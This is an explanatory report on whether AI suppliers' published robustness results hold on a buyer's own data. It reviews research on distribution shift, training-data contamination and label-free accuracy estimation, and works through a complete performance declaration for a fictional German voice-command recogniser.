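The GovAI suppliers volunteered for a programme that promotes disclosure, so their answers can't show what suppliers would write under a legal duty. Kuehnert and colleagues call for studies that compare different rules. They suggest studying whether the EU AI Act's compulsory documentation encourages or discourages openness, and how suppliers respond to a New York City law that specifies which figures a bias audit of hiring software must calculate.

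There is little evidence on this. Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models scored slightly higher than those that hadn't. Signing was voluntary, so companies that were already more open may have been more likely to sign. The three highest scorers all sold mainly to businesses, which suggests that customers' demands matter, but three companies are too few to show it.

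Because the EU delayed its high-risk rules, researchers could still collect suppliers' documents before the first of those rules apply in December 2027, and collect them again from the same suppliers a year later. Counting the results that state a test condition and number of test cases would be more useful than measuring the documents' length, because a new law could easily make them longer without adding results.

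The GovAI Coalition could run a quicker experiment by randomly assigning new suppliers either the current form or one with the three possible answers. In the sample, 18 of 39 suppliers (46%) gave at least one performance result. If the new form raised that share to 75%, the experiment would need about 40 suppliers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Hundreds of suppliers have used the FactSheet, so this seems feasible.

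Neither study would show whether suppliers had test results they didn't publish. To find out, an auditor could randomly sample suppliers that gave no result for noise and ask to search their internal test records. Suppliers that had withheld results would be the most likely to refuse, so the auditor would have to report the refusals too.

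## Whether a published robustness result holds on the buyer's data

A supplier measures robustness on its own test data, even when it reports the result completely and honestly. The result helps the maker of the voice-controlled bed only if it predicts how Befehl 2.1 will perform on wards and with patients the supplier never recorded. Researchers have studied whether robustness results hold on new data mostly with image models, so their findings are a better guide to what can go wrong with a speech recogniser than to how often it will.

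### From artificial noise to natural shift

Noise tests are convenient because a program can add blur or hiss to existing data very cheaply. It is less clear whether good results carry over to changes that nobody designed, such as photographs from a new source. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 image classifiers in 213 conditions to find out. They first had to separate robustness from general ability, since a better model usually does better on every test. Their measure is called effective robustness:

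effective robustness = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

Here acc₁ is the model's accuracy on familiar data, acc₂ is its accuracy on shifted data, and β(acc₁) is the accuracy that ordinary models with the same acc₁ usually reach on the shifted data. In one of the paper's examples, model A falls from 80% to 75% and model B from 90% to 76%. Suppose, with invented values, that ordinary models usually fall from 80% to 72%, or from 90% to 82%. Model A's effective robustness is then 75 − 72 = +3 points, and model B's is 76 − 82 = −6 points. A researcher would want to know what A's developer did, but a buyer might still choose B, which is slightly more accurate even on the shifted data.

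The main natural test was ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs that some of the same researchers had earlier helped collect by closely following ImageNet's original procedure. Among models with special robustness training or extra data, effective robustness on artificial corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, which accounts for about 6% of the variation between models. Training on far more data sometimes helped, but in the best case it reduced the drop on ImageNetV2 only from 8.6 to 7.5 points. Training on artificial distortions did help with some natural shifts. Models trained on them in a particular way had an effective robustness of 11.2 points on a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects.

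A more recent study of driving scenes is more encouraging. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested models that label every part of a street scene. They compared performance on artificially corrupted photographs with performance on real ones taken at night or in fog, rain or snow. The correlation averaged 0.76, but it was 0.87 for snow, 0.35 for fog, and only 0.27 between artificial brightness changes and real night scenes. The researchers conclude that nobody needs to photograph real shifts, but the weak correlation for fog is a good reason for a carmaker to do so.

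The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because Agnihotri and colleagues correlated plain performance, which includes general ability, while Taori and colleagues removed its effect. A noise test can therefore give a buyer some help in choosing between models. But if a supplier has trained its model to resist noise, the buyer can't conclude that it will also cope better with data from a new hospital. A correlation also reflects how the models rank, not how far their performance drops, so the best model could lose 5 points in artificial fog and 20 in real fog.

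Even the ranking of models by robustness is unreliable. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) compared ways of training vision models and found that their ranking on natural shifts did not hold on ImageNet-C, the standard corruption test. Two of the methods had only one training run each. *CNS-Bench* (2025) found that rankings can also change with the severity of a single corruption, which an average over all severities hides.

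### Accuracy on the line

If noise tests are a weak guide to natural shift, ordinary accuracy may be a better one. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data. For many shifts, the points lay very close to a line:

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = m × Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) + c

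The probit function, Φ⁻¹, converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 97.5% becomes 1.96. It stretches the scale near 100%, where each further point is harder to gain. The line explained 99.6% of the variation among 219 ImageNet models on ImageNetV2, and 98.4% among 162 models that classified satellite images from later years.

In one of the paper's simulations, the slope m is 0.7. With c at zero, the line gives these values:

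| Accuracy on familiar data | Accuracy on shifted data | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 72% | 8 |
| 90% | 82% | 8 |
| 95% | 88% | 7 |
| 99% | 95% | 4 |

If such a line held for German and Austrian speech, the bed maker could choose the recogniser with the best German result. It would still need m and c to predict the Austrian result, and both depend on the shift, so somebody would first have to test several models on labelled Austrian recordings. A supplier that had done so could publish the line as well as its own model's result, and buyers could then judge whether the model did unusually well or badly on Austrian speech for its German accuracy.

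### Hospitals that break the line

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects datasets with real distribution shifts, for example between hospitals, wildlife cameras and regions of the world. In one of them, Camelyon17, the model predicts whether a small patch of a tissue slide contains a tumour. The developer trains it on slides from three hospitals and tests it on slides from others, where staining and imaging differ.

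On Camelyon17, Miller and colleagues found no precise linear relationship between accuracy at familiar hospitals and accuracy at a new one. Models that got 95% right at the familiar hospitals got anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reports the same problem with a standard network, which got 96.6% on new patches from the training hospitals but 78.7% and 67.3% at two others. A supplier could truthfully have reported any of these three figures. The lowest is based on 85,054 patches, but they are less informative than that many independent samples, because patches from the same slide resemble each other and all five hospitals together supplied only 50 slides.

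Noise can weaken the linear relationship between models' accuracy on the original data and their accuracy on shifted data. When Miller and colleagues added plain random noise to small photographs, a straight line explained only 44% of the variation between models. When they gave the noise the same statistical structure as the photographs, the line explained 93%. The type of noise can therefore matter as much as its strength.

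Models that are more accurate on familiar data are sometimes less accurate on shifted data. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) showed that this happens in practice in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They warn that anyone who selects models by their accuracy on familiar data will then miss the ones that do best on shifted data. The usual cause is a spurious correlation, a shortcut that works on familiar data and fails elsewhere. For instance, a model might learn that a marking on one hospital's X-rays goes with a certain disease. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) found that wrong labels in the training data can combine with such shortcuts to produce this inverse relation.

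Models that are more accurate on familiar data can also be more accurate on a buyer's data overall, yet less accurate on a large part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models to find abnormalities in chest X-rays and tested them on images from a hospital system that had supplied no training data. Over all 71,433 test images, accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on the new hospital system's images had a correlation of 0.86. The researchers then used an algorithm to search for images on which this relation failed, and found a subset of 55,000, or 77% of the total, in which the correlation was −0.60. Models that did better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs.

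The algorithm searches for subsets where the correlation reverses, so some reversal is unsurprising. But random subsets of the same size kept a strong positive correlation, and the reversal also appeared in models that the algorithm had not used in its search. The correlation doesn't measure how much accuracy those patients lost. Since overall accuracy still rose, the gains on the other 23% of images must have been more than three times as steep as the losses on the 77%.

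In MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, one of the researchers says that the best model on average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of new data. That claim goes further than the paper's figures, which give the size of the largest subset in each dataset with a correlation of about −0.3. Many good models can still do well at that correlation. A hospital still needs results by patient group, from patients like its own.

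Benchmarks may also overstate how reliably a model's accuracy on its original data distribution predicts its accuracy on shifted data. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most popular tests contain no shift that would lower a model's accuracy for relying on a harmful shortcut. If they are right, a high correlation across those tests is weak evidence of how a model will perform in a hospital where the shortcut fails.

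### Models trained on much of the web

All of these studies depend on knowing which test data resemble the model's training data. This was easy to determine when developers trained on ImageNet's photographs, but it is much harder for a model trained on billions of items from the web, because those items may include the test items or others very like them.

*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) reports that the kinds of blur, noise and compression used in ImageNet-C are easy to find in LAION, a public collection of images and captions from the web. A high ImageNet-C score is still useful to a buyer whose images are blurred, but it is no longer evidence that a model can handle distortions absent from its training data. The paper therefore introduces six stranger distortions, such as rebuilding a picture from tiles of other pictures. Scores for nine models trained on web data varied more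 on the new test, with a standard deviation of about 27 points, compared with about 10 on older tests. The best models matched or beat the best of 19 human volunteers, so the results don't show that web-trained models are fragile in general. Few products will have to process pictures made of tiles, and the test can't replace testing on the buyer's own images.

A test may still not be out-of-distribution after copies of its items are removed from the training data. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) studied CLIP, an OpenAI model that links images to text. It removed training images that closely resembled the test images and found no significant loss of performance. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) then found that at least 6.4% of the 187 million remaining images, or about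 12 million, were drawings, paintings or other renditions. The model had therefore still seen many images of the same kind as the test images. When the researchers trained CLIP on natural photographs alone, it did noticeably worse on renditions.

If the supplier trained Befehl on the same clips that it later used for testing, the bed maker can't use the score to predict how well the model will perform. If the supplier trained it on other Austrians, the score may be a good predictor for Austria, but it is no evidence about Swiss patients. Calling the Austrian result "out-of-distribution" would invite buyers to assume that it applies to Swiss patients too.

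Familiar test items can also make a model look resistant to noise. *When a Zero-Shooter Cheats* (2026) measured how much age-estimation models changed their estimates when photographs were corrupted. General vision-language models were unusually stable on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, while specialised models were about equally stable on every collection. The paper attributes the general models' stability on CelebA to an identity shortcut, which presumably means that a model recognises the celebrity and relies less on how old the face looks. A company that checks customers' ages could not expect the same stability, because its customers are not celebrities.

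### What an out-of-distribution claim must disclose

Mayilvahanan and colleagues could do their analysis only because LAION is public. When a supplier keeps its training data secret, nobody outside can say which tests are out-of-distribution for its model. The supplier need not publish the data, but it has to disclose enough for a buyer to interpret the test:

| What to disclose | Example for Befehl 2.1 |
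|---|---|
| What the training data covered, including the data behind any model it started from | German adults in quiet rooms; 2% of clips from Austria |
| Whether the test domain was in training, and in which combinations | Austrians recorded for light commands only |
| Whether test items, near copies or the same speakers were in training, and how the supplier checked | No shared speakers; compared speaker lists and audio |
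| Whether the supplier used the test results to choose or adjust the model | No; it used a different set of Austrian speakers |
| Results for each site or group, with the number of independent speakers | Graz 78%, Vienna 82%, 100 speakers each |

The entry on combinations is easy to overlook. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) found that diverse training data helped CLIP handle new kinds of image. But models trained on some classes of object in a given style often did slightly worse on other classes in that style than models never trained on the style. By analogy, recordings of Austrians saying *Licht aus* may not help Befehl understand Austrians saying *Kopfteil hoch*.

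A supplier that built on another company's model may not know what data that model was trained on. If so, it should write "unknown" and test on recordings made after the underlying model was finished. This ensures that the test clips weren't in the underlying model's training data, but it can't show whether that data included speech from other Austrians.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

A buyer with thousands of recordings and nobody to label them might try one of two fairly simple methods for estimating the model's accuracy from its behaviour.

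The first method estimates accuracy from the model's confidence. Suppose Befehl gets 95% of the supplier's labelled German clips right. The bed maker finds the confidence threshold that 95% of all those clips exceed, then runs the model on its own unlabelled ward recordings. If 82% of the recordings exceed the threshold, the estimated accuracy is 82%. The supplier must provide confidence scores and either the labelled clips or the threshold.

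The second uses agreement, the share of inputs on which two models give the same answer, and *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) explains why this can work. Where accuracy follows a line, agreement tends to follow the same line, and it can be measured without labels. Suppose one pair of recognisers agrees on 90% of German clips and 82% of ward clips, and another pair on 80% and 72%. Those points fit the line in the earlier table, so a recogniser with 95% accuracy on German clips should get about 88% on the ward. When the models relied on spurious correlations, however, agreement lay above accuracy, which would make this estimate too high.

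Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, tried ten such methods on 1,444 models and 29 shifted datasets. They measured how well each method ranked the models, where 1 is a perfect ranking, 0 is no relation and −1 is exactly backwards:

| Shift | Confidence threshold | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial corruption of small photographs (CIFAR-10-C) | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| New photographs collected like the old ones (ImageNetV2) | 0.99 | 1.00 |
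| Satellite images from other times and regions | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Tissue slides from a new hospital (Camelyon17) | 0.30 | −0.64 |
| Chest X-rays of women who were ill (CheXpert) | 0.05 | −0.53 |

The methods did well on noise and badly on the medical shifts, where a wrong estimate could do the most harm. On Camelyon17, a hospital that picked the model with the highest agreement score would probably have picked a poor one. Another method, which compares the mix of a model's answers with the mix in labelled familiar data, scored 0.80 on Camelyon17 but −0.79 on the chest X-rays. Without labels, a hospital cannot tell which of these results applies to its own data.

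Yu and colleagues suspect overconfidence. In photographs of faces, for example, models that had learned to associate blond hair with women confidently misclassified blond men, and a confidence threshold counts those errors as correct answers. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) reports a related problem with perplexity, a score that gets worse when a model gives the right answer a low probability. On unfamiliar data, the most accurate saved version of the model had one of the worst perplexities, because its greater confidence made its remaining errors worsen the score much more.

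These rankings don't show how far off an accuracy estimate would be. A method could rank every model correctly and still overestimate each one's accuracy by 10 points. Yu and colleagues used rankings partly because only a few of the methods estimate accuracy itself.

Measuring how unfamiliar the buyer's inputs look is not a reliable way to tell whether a published robustness result will hold on them. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) compared the share of radar images that looked familiar with the accuracy of 50 versions of a classifier. The correlation was statistically significant for only one of four datasets, where it was only about 0.3. *Distance metrics predict out of distribution performance of AI oncology models* (2025) had more success on cancer models with a measure of how far one dataset would have to move to match another. The approach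 may therefore work for some products, but a buyer would need labelled data to find out whether it works for theirs.

Labelling a few cases is usually a better use of time than estimating accuracy without labels. If Befehl gets 85 of 100 labelled commands right, with one command per patient, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points. That is wide, but it doesn't depend on whether the model's confidence scores are accurate. Estimates without labels are more useful after launch, when a sudden fall in confidence at one hospital can show the bed maker where to collect labels first.

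### After the buyer changes the model

A supplier's figure describes the model before the buyer adapts it. Fine-tuning, which means training a pretrained model further on a particular task, can raise or lower robustness. Miller and colleagues found that fine-tuned models did better on both familiar and shifted data than models trained from scratch. On satellite images, both groups followed the same line relating accuracy on familiar data to accuracy on shifted data. On wildlife camera images, the fine-tuned models followed a different line, and a single training setting also affected the relation.

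They also cite work in which models gained accuracy but lost effective robustness during fine-tuning. Such a model may still be more accurate on shifted data than it was before. Suppose a pretrained model gets 80% on familiar data and 77% on shifted data, and fine-tuning raises these to 90% and 82%. Measured against the line in the earlier table, its effective robustness falls from 5 points to zero, even though its accuracy rises on both kinds of data. Sometimes accuracy on unfamiliar data does fall, as in the speech tests by Baranger and Maison, where noise training increased some networks' errors on new speakers.

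Robustness depends partly on how the model is fine-tuned. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) reports that penalising changes in the model's behaviour during fine-tuning consistently improved CLIP models on satellite images from new countries and later dates. In *CNS-Bench*, a classifier fine-tuned on an equal mix of ordinary and artificially shifted images improved on real shifted images without a significant loss on ordinary ones. The bed maker could likewise fine-tune on an equal mix of quiet and noisy clips, but it should keep Austrian speakers in the test even if it trains only for noise.

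A robustness result also depends on how long the model was trained. One model in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* scored 64.5% on ImageNet-C partway through training and 70.7% at the end, with no change to its structure. A supplier's result therefore applies only to the saved version that was tested, and a buyer that trains the model further would need to test it again.

Compression needs the same caution. It makes a model smaller or faster, for example by storing its numbers less precisely. Schnabl and colleagues' compressed language model scored lower on general knowledge than the full one, though compression may not be the only reason. A small fall in overall accuracy can also hide a much larger fall on rare inputs, such as commands spoken through an oxygen mask. The bed maker can check for this by running the full and compressed models on the clips it kept from its acceptance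 test.

### When a supplier's figure might be enough

The evidence best supports limited reliance on suppliers' results. If a supplier has measured a common disturbance, such as microphone hiss, with the same kind of microphone and the same version of the model as the bed maker's, the bed maker has little reason to repeat the test. It could also use suppliers' results to draw up a shortlist if all the suppliers used the same test.

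Supporting a claim about new sites takes results from many sites. Suppose a supplier has tested Befehl at 19 hospitals that had no part in its development, and the bed maker's first customer is a similar hospital. Before any results are known, there is a 1 in 20 chance that Befehl will perform worse at that hospital than at any of the 19. With only two outside hospitals, as in Camelyon17, the chance for a third is 1 in 3. If the bed maker sells to 100 similar hospitals, it should expect Befehl to perform worse at about five of them than at the worst of the 19.

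The bed maker could reasonably skip its own test if even the worst of the 19 results were comfortably above its minimum, the supplier had ruled out shared speakers, and nobody had modified the model since. The decision should also depend on what an error would do. This evidence might be enough for a command that switches off a light, but if the command raises the head section under a patient with a spinal injury, even a small chance of a ward where the model performs unusually badly seems too much.

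A spot check would take little effort in either case. Suppose the supplier claims 95% accuracy for Austrian speakers. The bed maker records one command from each of 50 Austrian patients, having decided beforehand to reject the claim if Befehl gets seven or more wrong. The chance of rejecting the claim is about 1% if Befehl's accuracy really is 95%, and about 90% if it is only 80%. Fifty recordings are too few to distinguish 95% accuracy from 92%, but they would probably be enough to detect a drop as large as those at the new hospitals in Camelyon17.

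## A complete declaration, worked through for one model

A spot check can refute a supplier's claim only if the claim is precise. A complete declaration for Befehl 2.1, the fictional command recogniser, would have twelve items and fit on about two pages. Suppose its supplier now wants to sell to factories as well as bed makers, and has added tests with recorded machine noise.

The last column of the table gives the basis for each item. "Law" means the EU AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to document the matter, so the maker may need the information from its supplier. "Standard" refers to ISO's draft on statistical methods. "Inference" marks an item that neither document calls for but that published test results give buyers good reason to request.

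| Item | What the supplier of Befehl 2.1 declares | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version | Befehl 2.1, uncompressed, processing live audio; a hash for every file | Law for the version; inference for settings and hashes |
| Intended domain and excluded uses | 20 set commands in German as adults in Germany speak it; not for children or emergency stops | Law and standard for the domain; inference for the exclusions |
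| Training data | German adults, mostly in quiet rooms; 2% of clips from Austria, light commands only; no test speakers in training | Law for source and scope; standard for separate test data |
| Disturbances tested | Ward noise 10 decibels below the speech; machine noise 20 and 10 decibels below; all mixed into quiet clips | Standard |
| Results, with one clip per speaker and 95% intervals | Quiet: 95% of 2,000 (94–96%). Ward noise: 90% of 500 (87–93%). Machine noise: 93% of 500 (91–95%) at 20 decibels, 88% (85–91%) at 10. Austrians in quiet: 80% of 200 (74–86%) | Law for tested performance; standard for separate results; inference for speakers and intervals |
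| Thresholds | In noise, a drop of at most 10 points and at least 85% correct; set three weeks before testing. None for Austrians | Standard; inference for the minimum and the date |
| Not tested | Austrians in noise; louder noise; two people talking at once; commands in the speaker's own words | Inference |
| Known failures | 60% correct through an oxygen mask; sometimes confuses *Licht an* and *Licht aus* | Law |
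| Unfamiliar inputs and wrong commands | 4% of 1,000 snippets of conversation triggered a command. Befehl chose a wrong command, instead of "unknown", for 1% of quiet clips, 3% in the louder machine noise and 6% of Austrian clips | Inference; the standard mentions detection as an option |
| Who ran the tests | The supplier; its head of testing signed the report; no outside check | Law for the signature; inference for the rest |
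| Access for buyers | A 30-day trial of the exact version, with confidence scores; results for every clip | Law for access by agreement; inference for the terms |
| When the declaration lapses | After any change to the weights, audio processing or numerical precision | Law for describing planned changes; standard for rechecking after hardware changes; inference for the lapse |

### Why a buyer needs each item

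The version identifies the model that the results belong to, and the training data helps a buyer judge which of its inputs will differ from what the model was trained on. The European Commission's *Annex IV* text lists both among the technical documentation for a high-risk system, along with how the maker used or modified any pretrained system from another company. Smaller companies may be able to write less, since the July 2026 amendment simplifies their documentation duties, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*.

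Listing excluded uses saves time for both the supplier and the buyer. For example, a company that wants a voice-operated emergency stop can quickly rule out Befehl. Owotogbe and colleagues include excluded uses among their requirements for an audit.

The supplier should name each disturbance because "noise" covers very different problems. In the NatWest tests, Haq and colleagues found an average word error rate of 9.8% with simulated echo, 11.8% with added noise and 20.0% with competing voices. Mohammadi and Zarei's tests of a seizure detector in hiss showed that severity matters as much as the type of disturbance. Befehl's supplier tested machine noise at two levels, so a buyer whose noise lies between them can expect a result between 88% and 93%.

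Separate results are useful only if the groups are narrow enough. One group in the NatWest tests combined Northern Irish, Welsh, Yorkshire and other accents, and under most conditions the assistant took the fewest fully correct actions for that group, whichever recogniser it used. "Austrian" could also be too broad. Befehl's 200 Austrians came from Graz and Vienna, so they are weak evidence about speakers from Vorarlberg in the far west, where the dialects are closer to Swiss German.

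If the supplier dates its thresholds, a buyer can check that they weren't chosen to fit the results. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* fixes its test items and scoring rules before anyone reviews a model's output, and a supplier can do the same with little extra work. Befehl's supplier set no threshold for Austrian speakers, so it can report the 80% result but can't claim under ISO's method that the model is robust to Austrian German.

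Suppliers are probably least willing to list what they haven't tested, but a buyer may assume that an unmentioned condition causes no trouble. A supplier can't list every untested condition, but it can list the foreseeable ones inside the intended domain and those just outside it, including combinations of conditions that it tested only separately.

The speaker's own wording belongs on that list because the test speakers read their commands from a script. When Blaschke and colleagues ran Whisper large-v3 on German dialects, it correctly transcribed 86% of the words shared by the dialects and Standard German but got 63% of the dialect-specific words wrong. Many Austrians would say *Licht abdrehen* instead of *Licht aus*, and the declared 80% doesn't cover commands phrased that way.

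Buyers can use known failures to decide what to avoid or test further. They also need to know what the model does when it fails, because a wrong command can be much worse than "unknown". In the NatWest tests, about 22% of the assistant's actions on clean recordings were wrong, and it abstained in only about a sixth of those failures. AESIA (2025) recommends that high-risk systems detect when they are operating outside their intended domain.

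The last three items let the buyer judge how far to trust the rest by stating whether anyone without a stake in the result has checked it, whether the buyer can check it, and when the figures stop applying. In the European Commission's text, Article 13 of the Act supports part of this by requiring the instructions for a high-risk system to describe any changes to the system and its performance that the maker planned at the time of the first conformity assessment. It doesn't require a supplier to withdraw old figures after an unplanned change, so the buyer needs a contract term for that.

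### The same claims in a brochure

The supplier could describe the same model and tests in seven short lines:

| Vague line | What it hides |
|---|---|
| "95% accurate" | The figure is for Germans in quiet rooms |
| "Robust to industrial noise" | 88% correct at the loudest level tested, which a factory may exceed |
| "Works with Austrian German" | 80% correct, and outside the domain the supplier designed for |
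| "Trained on diverse speakers" | 2% of clips came from Austria, all of them light commands |
| "Recognises when nobody is giving a command" | With 400 snippets of conversation a day, about 16 would trigger something |
| "Extensively tested" | Nobody outside the company checked, and nobody tested Austrians in noise |
| "Continuously improved" | The results may belong to a version that the supplier no longer sells |

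A buyer would struggle to prove any of these lines false. According to the European Commission's *Recital 74* text, makers of high-risk systems should communicate performance clearly and without misleading statements, but a recital explains a law's aims and creates no duty by itself.

### How an Austrian factory would read it

A fictional furniture factory near Salzburg wants its workers to be able to switch lamps on and off and move assembly tables by voice when their hands are full. It expects 50% of commands to come from Austrians, 20% from Germans in quiet areas, and 30% from Germans near machines.

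It can reweight the declared results to match that mix:

expected accuracy = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₖaₖ

Here w is each condition's share of the factory's commands and a is the declared accuracy in that condition. The conditions must not overlap, and the shares must add up to 1. For the factory, this gives

0.20 × 95% + 0.30 × 88% + 0.50 × 80% = 85.4%

This is nearly 10 points below the headline figure, even though the supplier reported everything honestly. To get the standard error, the factory multiplies each condition's share by its standard error, squares the results, adds them and takes the square root of the sum. The 95% interval runs from about 82.5% to 88.3%, and nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 200 Austrian clips.

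The interval doesn't cover the largest problem. The supplier recorded its Austrians in quiet rooms, but the factory's Austrians work beside the same machines as everyone else. If three-fifths of their commands also come from noisy areas, 30% of all commands will be noisy Austrian speech, which nobody has tested. The total depends on what the factory assumes about it:

| Assumption about Austrians in noise | Their accuracy in noise | Accuracy for the whole factory |
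|---|---|---|
| Noise makes no further difference | 80% | 85.4% |
| The two drops add up (7 + 15 points) | 73% | 83.3% |
| Noise reduces the odds of a correct answer by the same factor as for Germans | 61% | 79.6% |

The original 85.4% relies on the first assumption, which is hard to believe. If the factory needs at least 80% for the lamps, the other two assumptions lead to opposite decisions.

Tests of other systems don't settle which is right. *τ-Voice* (2026) tested voice agents on simulated customer-service calls, adding noise, accents and interruptions one at a time and then together. The separate losses added up to 16 percentage points for both Google's and xAI's agents, but the combined loss was 15 points for Google's and 10 for xAI's. With only 114 tasks, part of that difference could be chance, and the accents were synthetic. *PAREDA* (2026), a test of accented English, found that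 accents had little effect on accuracy once the researchers sped up the speech 1.5 times, apparently because speed had become the main difficulty. Both results suggest that 61% is pessimistic, but neither test used short German commands spoken beside a saw.

Reweighting also assumes that Befehl will do as well in each condition at the factory as it did in the supplier's test. That assumption might fail for the German workers too. Many people who commute to Salzburg live in Bavaria, and Befehl may do worse with broad Bavarian speakers than with the average German in the supplier's test.

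### Ask, test or reject

The factory should ask the supplier a question when the supplier already has the answer or could get it easily. The factory should test locally when the answer depends on its own site. It can reject the model without testing when the declared results rule out the use.

| Gap or problem | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Austrians in noise | Ask, then test locally | The supplier can mix its machine noise into its 200 Austrian clips, but that won't capture raised voices |
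| Bavarians among the 2,000 Germans | Ask | The supplier may know where its speakers came from |
| Noise louder than the supplier tested | Test locally | Only the factory can measure its own machines |
| Workers who use their own words | Test locally | Some may keep to the set commands after a little practice |
| Wrong commands that move a table | Reject for tables | The declared rate is already too high |
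| Voice-operated emergency stop | Reject for this use | The supplier excludes it |

For the lamps, the three conditions with declared results contribute 61.4 points to the total, so Befehl must get at least 62% of noisy Austrian commands right in the local test for the total to reach 80%. If 150 Austrian workers each give one command beside the machines and Befehl gets 72% right, the margin of error is about 7 points. That result would be clearly above 62%, although the other three figures are also somewhat uncertain.

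The tables need a different calculation because a wrong movement could hurt someone. Reweighting the declared rates of wrong commands gives 0.20 × 1% + 0.30 × 3% + 0.50 × 6% = 4.1%, with an interval from about 2.4% to 5.8%. If the factory accepts no more than 2%, Befehl fails even before it is tested on Austrian speakers in noise, where the rate would probably be higher. The factory could still use it if workers had to press a button to confirm each movement, but this wouldn't suit workers whose hands are full.

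If the supplier refused a trial before purchase, the factory should reject Befehl for the lamps as well, because it couldn't close the gap on noisy Austrian speech. With only the brochure, the factory would be in much the same position. It would have no figures to reweight and might budget for 95% accuracy.

### A general-purpose language model

The supplier of a general-purpose language model can't define a domain as narrow as 20 commands, because customers will use the model for insurance claims, homework and thousands of other tasks the supplier never considered. It can still list the tasks, languages and kinds of input it has tested, and state that everything else is untested. For example, it could report how often the model extracts the right total from clean receipts and from scanned ones. It should give separate results for several tasks, since in tests by Zhao and colleagues, typing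 errors barely affected one task but lowered scores on another by several points.

Several other items change. The version entry has to include the system's standing instructions, the maximum answer length and any tools, such as web search. For training data, the supplier can give the main languages and types of source, the date of the newest material, and how it searched for copies of the test questions. Instead of a rate for "unknown", it can report how often the model guesses when the correct response is "I don't know". If the supplier hosts the model, it should also promise to give notice before updating it.

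The buyer then has to write its own statement of the intended purpose and look for the tested tasks closest to it. A company that handles handwritten Polish delivery notes might find results for printed Polish and handwritten English. It could use those results to choose two or three models to test, but not to determine how well any of the models reads its notes.

The European Commission's *Annex XII* text doesn't entitle this buyer to any test results. Those belong in separate documentation, which suppliers must give the EU's AI Office and national authorities on request (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 53 AI Act Obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*). The buyer may therefore have no right to see relevant results that already exist, so it should ask for them in the contract.

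### What each kind of evidence can establish

The order below runs from the most to the least useful evidence for a buyer with a stated purpose:

| Rank | Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The buyer's test of the finished product on its own site | How well the product works there, in the conditions sampled | Rare conditions and later versions |
| 2 | Tests at several outside sites like the buyer's | The range of results that a similar site can expect | Where in that range the buyer will fall |
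| 3 | A test on one outside group, such as 200 Austrians | How well the model copes with one real change | Other groups, and the same group in noise |
| 4 | Noise mixed into the supplier's own clips | The effect of that noise at that loudness | New speakers and the way people talk in real noise |
| 5 | Accuracy on data from the same source as the training data | That the model has learned the task | Noise and unfamiliar inputs |
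| 6 | A general statement such as "robust" | Nothing measurable | Everything, though it gives the buyer something to ask about |

Suppliers can make fifth-rank evidence look impressive. *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR* (2026) cites two earlier Swiss German recognisers with word error rates of 17.5% and 17.1%, but neither had a reported test on a different collection of recordings. The paper describes its own 25.6% as an "honest baseline". The earlier models may well be better, but a Swiss buyer can't tell from their figures whether they would be as accurate on the buyer's own recordings.

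Independent testing makes any of these results more believable but doesn't raise its rank. The supplier's own figure of 80% for Austrians, if reported honestly, would help the Salzburg factory more than an audited 95% for Germans in quiet rooms. Public benchmarks help buyers compare suppliers, but their results can drop to the fifth rank or lower if the test items were in the training data.

Formal proofs don't fit into this order, because few buyers' decisions depend on the very small changes that such proofs cover.

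A local test also stops being the best evidence if it is run badly. A test with ten engineers reading commands in a meeting room would be less useful to the factory than the supplier's test with 200 Austrians.
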